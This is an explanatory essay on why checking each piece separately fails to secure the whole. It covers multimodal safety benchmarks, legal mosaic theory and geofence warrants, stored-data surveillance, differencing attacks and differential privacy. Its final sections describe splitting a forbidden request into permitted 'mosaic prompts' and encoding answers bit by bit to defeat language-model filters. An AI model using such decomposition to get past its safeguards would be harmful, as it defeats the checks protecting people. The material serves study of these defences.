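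The SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output") benchmark introduced tests of this kind in 2024 for vision-language models, which take both images and text. Researchers still use it, for example in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). In *VLSU* (2026), Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues built a larger framework at Apple. An earlier version, *JOINTMMSAFE*, reported accuracy above 90% when the image or the text alone gave a clear signal, and lower accuracy when the model had to interpret them together. Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, gives the lower figure as 20–55%.

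In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) object that most of the separate images and texts in VLSU were borderline, which makes VLSU a less pure test of harm from combination. Their benchmark, MuPHI, has 659 harmful and 971 harmless images with captions. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Guessing scores about 50. They also tried asking each model to describe the image and the text separately before judging the combination.

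| Model | Direct judgement | Separate descriptions first |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 67.0 |

GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the best current score may be higher. Saha and colleagues found that the open models tended to call harmless pairs harmful and that only GPT-5.5 recognised harmless pairs reliably, so the open models' low scores do not mean that they let most harmful combinations through. In a stricter test, the researchers kept the image and changed the caption so that the correct answer flipped. Models judged both versions correctly at most 35% of the time.

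A high score can also mislead, because a classifier may reach it using only the images or only the text. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could use the images alone to help separate safe from unsafe examples in each of five public benchmarks. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, simple colour statistics of the images were enough for a perfect 1.0. The researchers then paired identical photographs with harmless and harmful requests, so that the image could not help. A classifier that saw a grey rectangle instead of the photograph still reached 0.96, because it could identify the harmful requests from their wording.

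Researchers built groups of four cases. Each case pairs a safe or hazardous scene with a request to describe it or act in it, and only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that sees only the image must give both hazardous cases the same score, and one that sees only the text must score both requests to act the same, so neither can rank the unsafe case first in more than half of the groups. Classifiers that read the internal states of two small vision-language models ranked it first in 96% and 93% of groups, so those states contain the information needed to identify the unsafe case. But classifiers trained on one benchmark scored only 0.48 to 0.67 AUROC on others, which is too poor for a working filter.

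The same four cases show the limits of running a text filter and an image filter side by side. To stop the unsafe case, either the image filter must block the hazardous scene or the text filter must block the request to act, and either choice also blocks a harmless case. *JOINTMMSAFE* includes a real example of this trade-off from Google's Gemini 1.5, now an old model. Changing the model's instructions cut its refusals of borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4%, but it then refused only 53.9% of the unsafe content.

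Substitution can also happen in a model's output. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) showed that a model whose safety training covered only text could still generate unsafe images. They also found that leading models could draw famous film artwork almost perfectly but got crucial details wrong when describing it. A developer who tests a model's knowledge by asking for written answers could therefore underestimate what it can draw.

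Whether text or images are the weaker channel varies between tests. In *Text2VLM* (2025), small open models refused harmful prompts less often when the prompts combined text and images than when they were text only. But in the multilingual tests of *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average when the harmful intent was in the text, and 32% when it was mainly in the image. These results don't contradict each other, because *Text2VLM* compares versions of the same prompts and *Lingua-SafetyBench* compares different kinds of attack. Still, a developer would be unwise to guard only the channel that did worse in one test.

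### When a rule about one channel is justified

A modality rule makes the most sense when the kind of data it restricts is much more accurate than the substitutes, or much harder to avoid giving away. Faces meet both conditions. People can't change their face as easily as they can take off a coat, and police already hold large collections of photographs with names attached.

Even a modest difference in accuracy can affect how well a ban on face recognition protects people. Suppose software can track a person from one camera to the next 95% of the time by face and 80% of the time by clothing. Over ten such steps, if errors are independent, it would succeed 60% of the time by face but only 11% by clothing, so a ban on using faces would protect her quite well. If clothing search improved to 92% per step, it would succeed 43% of the time, and the same ban would protect her much less. Legislators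 who restrict only faces therefore need to check periodically how accurate the alternatives have become.

The best defence of limiting the emotion ban to biometric data is probably that workers can more easily avoid revealing their feelings in text. A worker chooses the words of an email, but her voice may reveal a feeling she wants to keep to herself. The defence is weaker for call transcripts, because she has to keep talking and has little time to choose her words.

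By the same test, there is reason to protect telephone metadata at least as well as the content of calls, contrary to the traditional rule. A caller can encrypt what she says or speak guardedly, but the phone company must know which number to connect, so metadata is harder to avoid disclosing.

A filter for one channel is also enough when the harm is entirely in that channel. For example, software that blurs number plates in uploaded photographs does not need to process the captions.

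## Collecting data now and analysing it later

Delayed face searches and studies of telephone metadata both depend on someone having kept the data. This kind of surveillance has four stages: capture, storage, query and action. The robbery behind the Supreme Court of the United States' *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went through all of them:

- Capture: Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, even when its owner was not using it.
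- Storage: Google kept these records in one central repository. More than 500 million people had turned the service on.
- Query: in June 2019, 25 days after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, police applied for a warrant to make Google find the phones that had been nearby.
- Action: police used the answer to identify Okello Chatrie, and prosecutors charged him.

Most rules govern only one or two of these stages:

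| Rule | Stage it governs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live face identification | Capture and query, when one closely follows the other | A later query |
| Italy's seven-day limit on footage of public events | Storage | Queries within the seven days |
| US warrant requirement for GPS trackers on cars | Capture | Records that companies already hold |
| US warrant requirement for phone location records | Query | Capture and storage by the company |
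| EU rule that two people must confirm a live face match | Action | Everything before the match |

Different people are often responsible for different stages, so the gaps are easy to overlook. If a company collects data and the police analyse it later, each can say that it did not do the other's part.

### Cheap analysis makes old data more valuable

For a long time, the cost of analysis limited what anyone could do with stored recordings. A search is worth running when

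$$pB > cn,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $B$ is the value of succeeding, $n$ is the number of hours of material and $c$ is the cost of examining one hour.

Suppose a railway holds 100,000 hours of video. Finding a particular thief in it would be worth $50,000, and the chance of success is one in five, so the expected benefit is $10,000. Paying staff $20 an hour to watch it all would cost $2 million, while software that costs five cents per hour of video would cost $5,000. The software therefore makes the search worth running, even though the railway hasn't recorded anything new.

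People still have to check the results. If the software returns 500 clips and each takes five minutes to check, that adds about 42 hours of work, or $833, which is far too little to restore the old barrier.

AI also widens the range of questions people can ask about stored data. Older software could search recorded calls for a keyword, but a language model can look for callers who seem to be thinking of leaving their jobs, even if they never say so directly. Someone who agreed in 2019 to let a company record her calls could not easily have foreseen that search, and neither could a regulator who assessed the risk at the time. A judgement about risk made when the data is collected therefore goes out of date as analysis improves.

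### The mosaic theory

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. According to the mosaic theory, many observations that are each lawful without a warrant can together amount to a search. In this kind of decomposition, the police take the small steps and a court decides whether to assess them together.

A federal appeals court in Washington adopted the theory in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had put a GPS tracker on Antoine Jones's car and followed it for four weeks without a valid warrant. Earlier cases allowed police to follow a car on public roads because anyone could see it there. The court reasoned that no stranger would watch every trip for a month, so Jones had not exposed the whole pattern to the public. The pattern also revealed more than the separate trips. For example, visiting a bar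 every morning suggests a drinking problem in a way that a single visit does not.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), mainly because police had physically attached the device to Jones's car. Five justices went further in two concurring opinions. Samuel Alito, joined by three others, reasoned that long surveillance had once been so difficult and expensive that people could reasonably expect police not to attempt it in most cases. He thought four weeks was clearly too long but did not say where the limit was. Sonia Sotomayor also worried about short-term surveillance, since a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private.

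Orin Kerr, a law professor, set out the main objections to the mosaic theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts had traditionally examined police conduct one step at a time. Under the mosaic theory, an officer can't know on the first day whether she is conducting a search, because that depends on what she does later. Courts would also have to decide how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search, whether to count GPS data and phone records together, and whether to combine the work of two agencies. Kerr preferred to keep judging each step separately. He argued that if a technology gave police too much power, a court could treat every use of it as a search.

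These are strong objections to using the theory as a working rule, but they don't show that the harm is imaginary. Kerr asks what unit to judge, and someone has to choose one even if no choice is natural.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied some of the same reasoning to stored data. Police had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, which gave an average of 101 locations a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that accessing seven days of these records was a search, but did not decide whether accessing a shorter period would be. The majority was particularly concerned that phone companies had already recorded nearly everyone, so police could choose their suspect afterwards, as they can with recorded video.

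The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended this to aerial photography in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contractor's planes photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to twelve hours a day, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days. The city argued that police could not follow anyone from one day to the next, because people appeared only as dots and the planes did not fly at night. The court disagreed by eight votes to seven, because analysts could work out who a dot was from the house it left in the morning, or by comparing the images with data from street cameras and number-plate readers.

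The majority held that police conducted a search when they accessed the images, so that was when they needed a warrant. On that reasoning alone, a city could keep photographing everyone as long as officers got a warrant before looking at the images.

### Chatrie v. United States

The warrant in *Chatrie* was a geofence warrant, which asks for everyone in an area instead of naming a suspect. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. This one had three steps:

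| Step | Phones | Data that Google supplied |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 19 | Locations within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names |
| 2 | 9 | Locations anywhere during two hours, without names |
| 3 | 3 | Names and contact details |

Chatrie's phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential district right afterwards. He asked the trial court to exclude the data. The judge found the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit then held that obtaining two hours of data that Chatrie had voluntarily given to Google was not a search. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

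On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that police had conducted a search. Four other justices joined Elena Kagan's opinion. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with the result. He would have treated the location history as Chatrie's property, like a diary that he had left with Google.

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about someone's life. Kagan answered that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She added that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much police learn, and that in the leading wiretap case they had recorded only 18 minutes. Finally, she noted that police had picked their two hours, with hindsight, from a database that covered all of a user's movements.

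The decision therefore protects even a short record, and a police request counts as a search even if it asks for less data. Aggregation still matters in the third answer, but it depends on the size of the database rather than the size of the request. That makes good sense for stored data, because an officer with a database can choose the most relevant two hours, while an officer who follows a car for two hours sees only what happens during that time.

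Kagan also saw that police could get around a time allowance by splitting their requests. If police could have six hours of data without a warrant, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would parallel state and federal investigations get twice as much? The Court avoided these questions by having no allowance, which is close to what Kerr had suggested for technologies that give police too much power.

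The rule still depends on the kind of data. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. Kagan held that location history is different because it reveals so much and because users don't share it in any ordinary sense. Google repeatedly prompted them to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it.

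Alito dissented, pointing out that users could do without Location History, that the request covered only two hours, and that it centred on a public place. Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on these points. Clarence Thomas joined only the part in which Alito argued that the Court should not have decided the question. There, Alito called the opinion advisory because the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep the evidence in the case anyway.

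Alito also asked why location records should have more protection than bank records, which can show donations, medical visits and much else. The majority has an answer for some cases, since a phone's position is recorded all day and a bank card creates a record only when someone pays. But that answer is incomplete, because an AI system that combined a year of purchases, web searches and payments between friends could produce a portrait about as intimate as a location log. *Chatrie* does not settle whether police would need a warrant for those records.

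The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. That court must examine each step for probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence) and particularity (a sufficiently precise description of what police may search). Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would already have found the second and third steps invalid, because the warrant let officers choose, without returning to a judge, which phones to examine more closely.

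NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees with Alito that the ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant, or how the decision affects warrants for everyone who typed a particular search term, where police also start with a database and look for a suspect.

### Intelligence agencies and purchased data

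US intelligence law more explicitly separates acquiring data from querying it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general terms of collection once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets.

Foreigners correspond with Americans, so the resulting databases contain Americans' messages too. Agencies may not use Section 702 to target an American, but the FBI can later search the stored messages for an American's name or email address. As Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt in June 2026, the FBI can read the American side of a conversation without a warrant. A 2024 law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve most of these searches in advance, and largely forbids searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

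Supporters of the present system argue that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, so looking at them is not a new search. They also point out that some queries concern victims, such as a company under attack by foreign hackers, for whom officers could hardly show probable cause. Opponents reply that agencies avoided the need for a warrant by targeting a foreigner, and should not be able to rely on that when they search the messages for information about an American. *Chatrie* strengthens the opponents' argument, because the Court treated access to stored data as a search in its own right. But that case concerned an ordinary criminal investigation and records held by a company, so it does not decide the matter.

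Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the anoni.net community, collection has continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection run until that expires. The lapse also has not removed the data agencies already hold.

EFF opposes renewal without a warrant requirement, as the title of its *The 702 Ultimatum* shows. In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some of the law's supporters wanted to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Congress had not settled the question by 18 November.

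Agencies can also buy data. Brokers sell location records from phone apps, and agencies have taken the view that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to hand over records but not when it pays for them. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it kept purchased American location data in a separate database and had allowed staff to search it five times in two and a half years. The agency itself wrote the rule limiting these queries. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. *Chatrie* does not settle whether *Carpenter* covers purchases, because Google handed over its data under a warrant.

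Purchased data was also central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy scattered records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

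The department replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it had no interest in conducting it. This does not really answer Amodei, whose example was an analysis that current law may well allow. The department also objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. That objection is serious because voters can replace a government but not a company's management.

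After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The lawsuit was about whether the government could penalise Anthropic in this way, so it was unlikely to decide whether agencies may analyse purchased data in bulk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and soon amended it to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. How much this prohibits depends on the meaning of "deliberate", since an analysis aimed at foreigners can still cover many Americans.

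### Encrypted traffic stored for later decryption

All the query rules so far work only if whoever holds the data obeys them. A foreign intelligence service that records encrypted internet traffic has no reason to obey them. It can store messages it cannot read today and wait for a way to decrypt them.

Two computers that set up an encrypted connection typically exchange public numbers, and each combines the other's number with its own secret to produce a shared key. An eavesdropper can record the public numbers and the encrypted messages, but finding the key from them takes too much computation. If someone later finds a fast method, the eavesdropper can use it on the recording to recover the key and read the messages. This works even if the computers deleted their secrets long ago, because the recording contains all the information the method requires.

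This possibility became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to such standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

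According to the statement, the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. Traffic encrypted with an affected algorithm and recorded years ago is therefore as weak as traffic sent today. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (advisory quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

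The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for how urgently an organisation should change its encryption. Let $x$ be the number of years its data must stay secret, $y$ the years it needs to change systems, and $z$ the years until an adversary can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed too early if

$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose a clinic must keep medical histories secret for thirty years ($x$), needs two years to change its systems ($y$), and faces an adversary who will break the old encryption in ten ($z$). Then $x + y$ is 32, far more than ten. Even if the clinic switched tomorrow, the adversary could read the histories it sent yesterday while they were still sensitive. Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they have briefed can estimate $z$ well for the new weaknesses, because the public does not know how practical an attack would be.

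No later rule can protect encrypted traffic that an adversary has already copied. A clinic can delete its own records and Congress can forbid the decryption, but neither affects a copy in another country. The only partial remedy is to make the contents useless, which works for a password that a company can change but not for a patient's medical history.

### Retention limits, deletion and warrants

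When the holder does obey the law, legislators can limit how long it keeps data, make it delete particular records, or require a warrant for each query. Police applied for the warrant 25 days after the Midlothian robbery. Google would have deleted the records by then under a seven-day limit, like Italy's for event footage, but would still have had them under a thirty-day limit.

Short retention will therefore prevent police from solving some crimes, especially those that victims report late. It also protects people from misuse of their data by anyone, including thieves, dishonest employees and future governments with different laws. A stolen database contains about 260 times as many days of records under a five-year limit as under a seven-day limit.

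US law can reduce this problem by letting police require an internet company to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant. Officers in Midlothian could have asked Google the morning after the robbery to keep the records of phones near the credit union, and everyone else's could have expired on schedule. This works for a bank robbery, where the time and place are obvious, but not for a fraud that nobody notices for a year.

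Deletion has to include anything the holder has derived from the data. If a stadium deletes its video but keeps a face template for each visitor, or an AI-written summary of who met whom, it has kept most of what made the video sensitive. Italy's rule against biometric processing before an offence helps because there should be no templates to overlook when the video is deleted.

A warrant requirement keeps the data available for serious cases and makes an officer justify each search. It works better when someone other than the police holds the data. In *Chatrie*, officers first asked for further data on all 19 phones, and Jackson observed that they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. If the police had held the database, no company could have objected. The FBI itself holds the Section 702 data it queries, so enforcement depends much more on internal logs and later audits.

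The requirement also needs a definition of "query" that covers automated analysis. An AI system could read every stored message and alert an officer to suspicious ones before she searches for anyone. Legislators may overlook this if they picture a query as an officer typing a name into a search box. A sensible rule would count the system's first pass as the query, because a warrant to open the alerts would come after the system had already analysed everyone's messages.

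Google chose another solution in July 2025, when it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. Police with a warrant can still examine a known suspect's phone, but Google says it can no longer tell them who was near a crime scene. A retention limit can't prevent the second kind of search while leaving the first possible. But Google's change applies only to its own service. Starbucks, for example, collects precise locations through its apps, and NC Criminal Law notes that the company's privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

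## Why checking each step separately cannot secure the whole

A rule about queries can fail even when everyone obeys it, because several permitted answers can be combined to work out a forbidden one. Suppose a company lets its managers ask for payroll totals but never for one person's salary. A manager asks for the total for all 50 staff, which is $3,140,000, and then for the 49 staff other than the director, which is $2,955,000. Neither total alone reveals anyone's salary, but subtracting the second from the first gives the director's, $185,000.

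This is a differencing attack, and it also works if someone asks the same question on two dates. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who can see how many employees currently receive prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a woman starts work, the employer learns something sensitive about her from two counts that seem harmless.

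### Minimum group sizes and query histories

Refusing any query about a small group rarely protects individuals, and *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed why. Its example is a college with 12 employees whose database rejects queries about fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the figure for eleven employees from the figure for all 12. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor. The database will give the total salary of the five women, $90,000, and of the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000, so Dodd must earn the difference of $15,000.

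This version works only if the questioner already knows enough about Dodd to single her out. Denning and colleagues also found a version that needs no such knowledge. The questioner picks one large group $T$, such as the men, and uses it to find the total $q(C)$ for any group $C$ that is too small to ask about:

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - \big[q(T) + q(\text{not } T)\big].$$

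Everyone is in at least one of the two enlarged groups, and only the members of $C$ are in both, so adding the two groups' totals and subtracting the overall total leaves the total for $C$. For Dodd, this is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, again $15,000. Such a $T$ can exist only if the minimum group size is no more than a quarter of the database. Denning and colleagues concluded that almost all databases have one and that it is usually easy to find. Much stricter limits would make the database useless for statistics and still would not secure it.

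The database could instead keep a record of the answers it has given. *Secure Databases* (1979) pointed out that even the sophisticated access controls of the time kept no such record. But Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn that one problem with auditing this history is that a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose an auditor blocks any answer that would disclose someone's exact salary. A manager learns that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carla is $90,000, and then asks for the highest among Ann and Ben. If that were also $90,000, the answer would not show which of them earns it, so the auditor would allow it. If the auditor refuses, the manager can therefore infer that Carla earns $90,000.

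The auditor could avoid this by deciding without looking at the salaries, but it would then have to refuse the question in every case. Checking can also take too long to be practical. If users can write complex enough queries, there may be no procedure that always determines whether two of them form a differencing attack.

### Reconstruction from inaccurate answers

A database can also make its answers slightly wrong, but Dinur and Nissim proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003) that small errors are not enough to protect privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof in plain terms.

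Suppose 1,000 employees vote in a strike ballot that splits evenly, and an attacker knows everything about them except how they voted. For any group of employees, the database gives the number who voted yes, with an error of up to 50. The attacker asks about every possible group and then writes down any list of 1,000 votes that fits all the answers, and at most 200 of those votes can be wrong.

To see why, suppose the list wrongly shows more than 100 yes-voters as having voted no. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly those people. The true count for that group is over 100, and the list's count is zero. No answer can be within 50 of both, so the attacker would already have rejected the list. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 100 people.

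Nobody can ask about all $2^{1000}$ groups, so this attack is only a proof of principle. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that asks about random groups, and the number of questions it needs grows only in proportion to the number of people. A standard optimisation method then recovers nearly all the votes, provided the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here.

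Reconstruction also works on real systems. Researchers recovered data from Diffix, a commercial product meant to prevent reconstruction. Diffix added less noise than *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* shows is needed. The US Census Bureau demonstrated a larger reconstruction in 2018 and changed how it protected the 2020 census.

However, blocking reconstruction does not by itself protect privacy. If the database secretly discarded half the employees' votes and answered from the rest, no attacker could reliably recover 75% of the votes, but the database could still expose every vote it kept.

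### Differential privacy as a budget

Dwork and Roth summarise these results as a law: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". Differential privacy is a way to calculate how much each answer contributes. An algorithm $M$ that answers queries is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D_0$ and $D_1$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible answers,

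$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_1) \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The parameter $\delta$ allows a tiny probability of a worse leak.

The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most one person could change the answer, divided by $\varepsilon$. If salaries are between zero and $200,000, a payroll total released with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ will be off by $2 million on average. An error that large makes the total useless for an employer with 50 staff, but it would hardly matter for one with 50,000 staff and a payroll of $3 billion.

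Composition theorems give the combined leakage of several answers. Under basic composition, $k$ answers that each satisfy $\varepsilon$ together satisfy $k\varepsilon$. Murtagh and Vadhan (2018), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, also give the advanced bound. It accepts an additional failure probability $\delta'$ in exchange for a total of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}\,\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

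For 100 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with $\delta' = 10^{-6}$, the square root is about 52.6, so the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05. Their total is about 6.3, compared with 10 under the basic bound.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic bound | Advanced bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

Both bounds are valid, so a designer can use the smaller one. In this example, the basic bound is smaller for up to 34 queries. The advanced bound grows more slowly because the random errors partly cancel out. Steinke explains that the worst case for basic composition requires the noise in every answer to fall on the same side, which has a probability of $2^{-100}$ for 100 answers.

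Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman's record is in a clinic's database. One answer at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can raise that estimate to at most 1.1%. After 100 such answers, the estimate could reach about 85% under the advanced bound, apart from the one-in-a-million failure. These are upper limits, and most attackers would learn less. Still, a clinic that approved each query because that query alone leaked almost nothing would have no useful guarantee about the 100 answers together.

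Designers therefore treat $\varepsilon$ as a budget to divide among queries. Giving one query a larger share makes its answer more accurate but leaves less for the others. The exact total is hard to calculate when queries have different values of $\varepsilon$, but Murtagh and Vadhan found an efficient way to approximate it. In their tests with equal values, the exact total was 30–40% below the advanced bound.

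### The same problem in language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied similar reasoning to filters on language models. They describe a filter as a function that lets a reply through if it belongs to a set $P$ of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A forbidden text $w$ can often be built from permitted pieces:

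$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n), \qquad e_i \in P \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $S$ is the structure that joins the pieces. The paper calls requests for such pieces "mosaic prompts", much as lawyers speak of a mosaic of police observations.

For example, a school might let its chatbot help with homework but not write essays. A student asks for an outline in one session, an opening paragraph in another, and three arguments with evidence over the next two sessions. Each request is ordinary homework help. The filter can ensure that every reply belongs to $P$, but it has no access to the other sessions or to the student's plan for combining them.

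Making $P$ smaller does not solve the problem until the model is nearly useless. In the extreme case, the filter lets the treasure-hunt chatbot say only "good morning" or "good evening". A visitor can still ask it to say "good morning" if the first binary digit of the winning locker's number is 1, and "good evening" if it is 0. If the lockers are numbered from 0 to 99, seven such questions, one for each digit, identify the winning one. This works only if the model can follow the instruction and the questions are not blocked, and an input filter might well block them.

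The paper also argues that a filter cannot always judge even a single text correctly. No algorithm can determine what every possible program will do, and a reply in a secret code could mean anything to someone who knows the code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result about programs does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. But the argument about splitting would hold even if the filter judged every individual text correctly.

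The argument concerns guarantees, though, so a filter may still catch a clumsily split task.

### Measuring what the user learns

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure this risk and distinguished two kinds of attacker. A security adversary, such as someone using a jailbreak, succeeds if the model produces a forbidden output, while an inferential adversary succeeds by learning the forbidden answer, even if every output is acceptable. In the paper's tests, a smaller model acted as the inferential adversary by breaking questions into smaller ones for a stronger model to answer.

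For a question with one correct answer, let $p_0$ be the probability the attacker gives that answer before the conversation, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

$$p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0},$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although only the first leaves the attacker with a usable answer. Multiplying by $p_1$ makes the first leak 100 times as large, at 2.9 bits against 0.03. The measure also ignores growing confidence in wrong answers, since a provider does not mind if the attacker reaches a harmless conclusion.

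To guarantee safety, a provider must limit the expected leakage for every set of questions and every attacker it considers. If each reply leaks at most $\varepsilon$ bits, the paper's bound on the leakage from $k$ replies is $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for dependence between them. This bound resembles basic composition. According to the paper, the extra term disappears if, for example, all the replies follow from a single true fact.

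The result depends heavily on what the provider assumes attackers already know, as the treasure hunt shows:

| What the visitor knows | What the visitor learns | Chance of naming the right locker | Leakage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | The row | 1% → 10% | 0.33 bits |
| The row | The column | 10% → 100% | 3.3 bits |
| Nothing | Both | 1% → 100% | 6.6 bits |

A provider that considered only complete beginners would set $\varepsilon$ at 0.33 bits and expect two replies to leak at most 0.66 bits. The real total is ten times that, even though both replies follow from one fact. If the provider also considers a visitor who already knows the row, $\varepsilon$ rises to 3.3 bits and the bound of $2\varepsilon$ holds. The limit for a single reply must therefore be strict enough for someone who already has the other pieces.

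### The cost to honest users

An earlier version, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), includes a simple defence that meets such a limit, $\varepsilon$. The system gives its real reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. If the worst reply would leak $L$ bits, then $t = \varepsilon / L$, or 1 if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $L$. An honest user gets a fraction $t$ of the model's usual value.

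Suppose the treasure-hunt organisers want a hundred questions to leak at most one bit in total, so that $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Since the worst reply leaks 3.3 bits, the chatbot would give a real answer to about one question in 330. The steward who needs to know which aisle to keep clear would probably give up and ask a colleague.

Cleverer defences might cost less, but *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* also gives a limit for any defence of this kind. If $U$ is the information an honest user gains from a reply, then

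$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf(D + B),$$

where the infimum covers every attacker and forbidden question the provider considers. $D$ is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the attacker's. $B$ is how much the reply strengthens the attacker's belief in permitted answers, such as the wrong lockers.

For a visitor who asks when the cloakroom closes, $D$ is large because knowing the winning locker would not help answer that question, so the bound hardly restricts the reply. For the steward, $D$ is zero because anyone who knew the winning locker would also know its row. The more the information honest users want overlaps with what attackers want, the more safety limits how useful the replies can be to honest users.

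### What the argument assumes

The argument against separate checks assumes that the user can split and reassemble the task and ask enough questions, and that the provider has good reason to permit the pieces. It is much weaker if any of these assumptions is false.

Splitting a task into steps requires knowledge. *LLM Censorship* notes that a model which can print every letter of the alphabet can in principle supply any forbidden text, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. Some questions have no useful parts, such as a request for a single number from a reference table. In the tests for *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, the attacking model sometimes just repeated the original question. At other times it asked about a computer program without including the code, so the stronger model could not answer.

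This protection will probably weaken. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* predicts that open models will become better at dividing tasks, and a user may be able to get the plan from the same model that supplies the pieces. Software can also reassemble the pieces. If an AI agent sends its outputs to an email system, that system may combine harmless parts into a harmful action without anyone understanding the whole.

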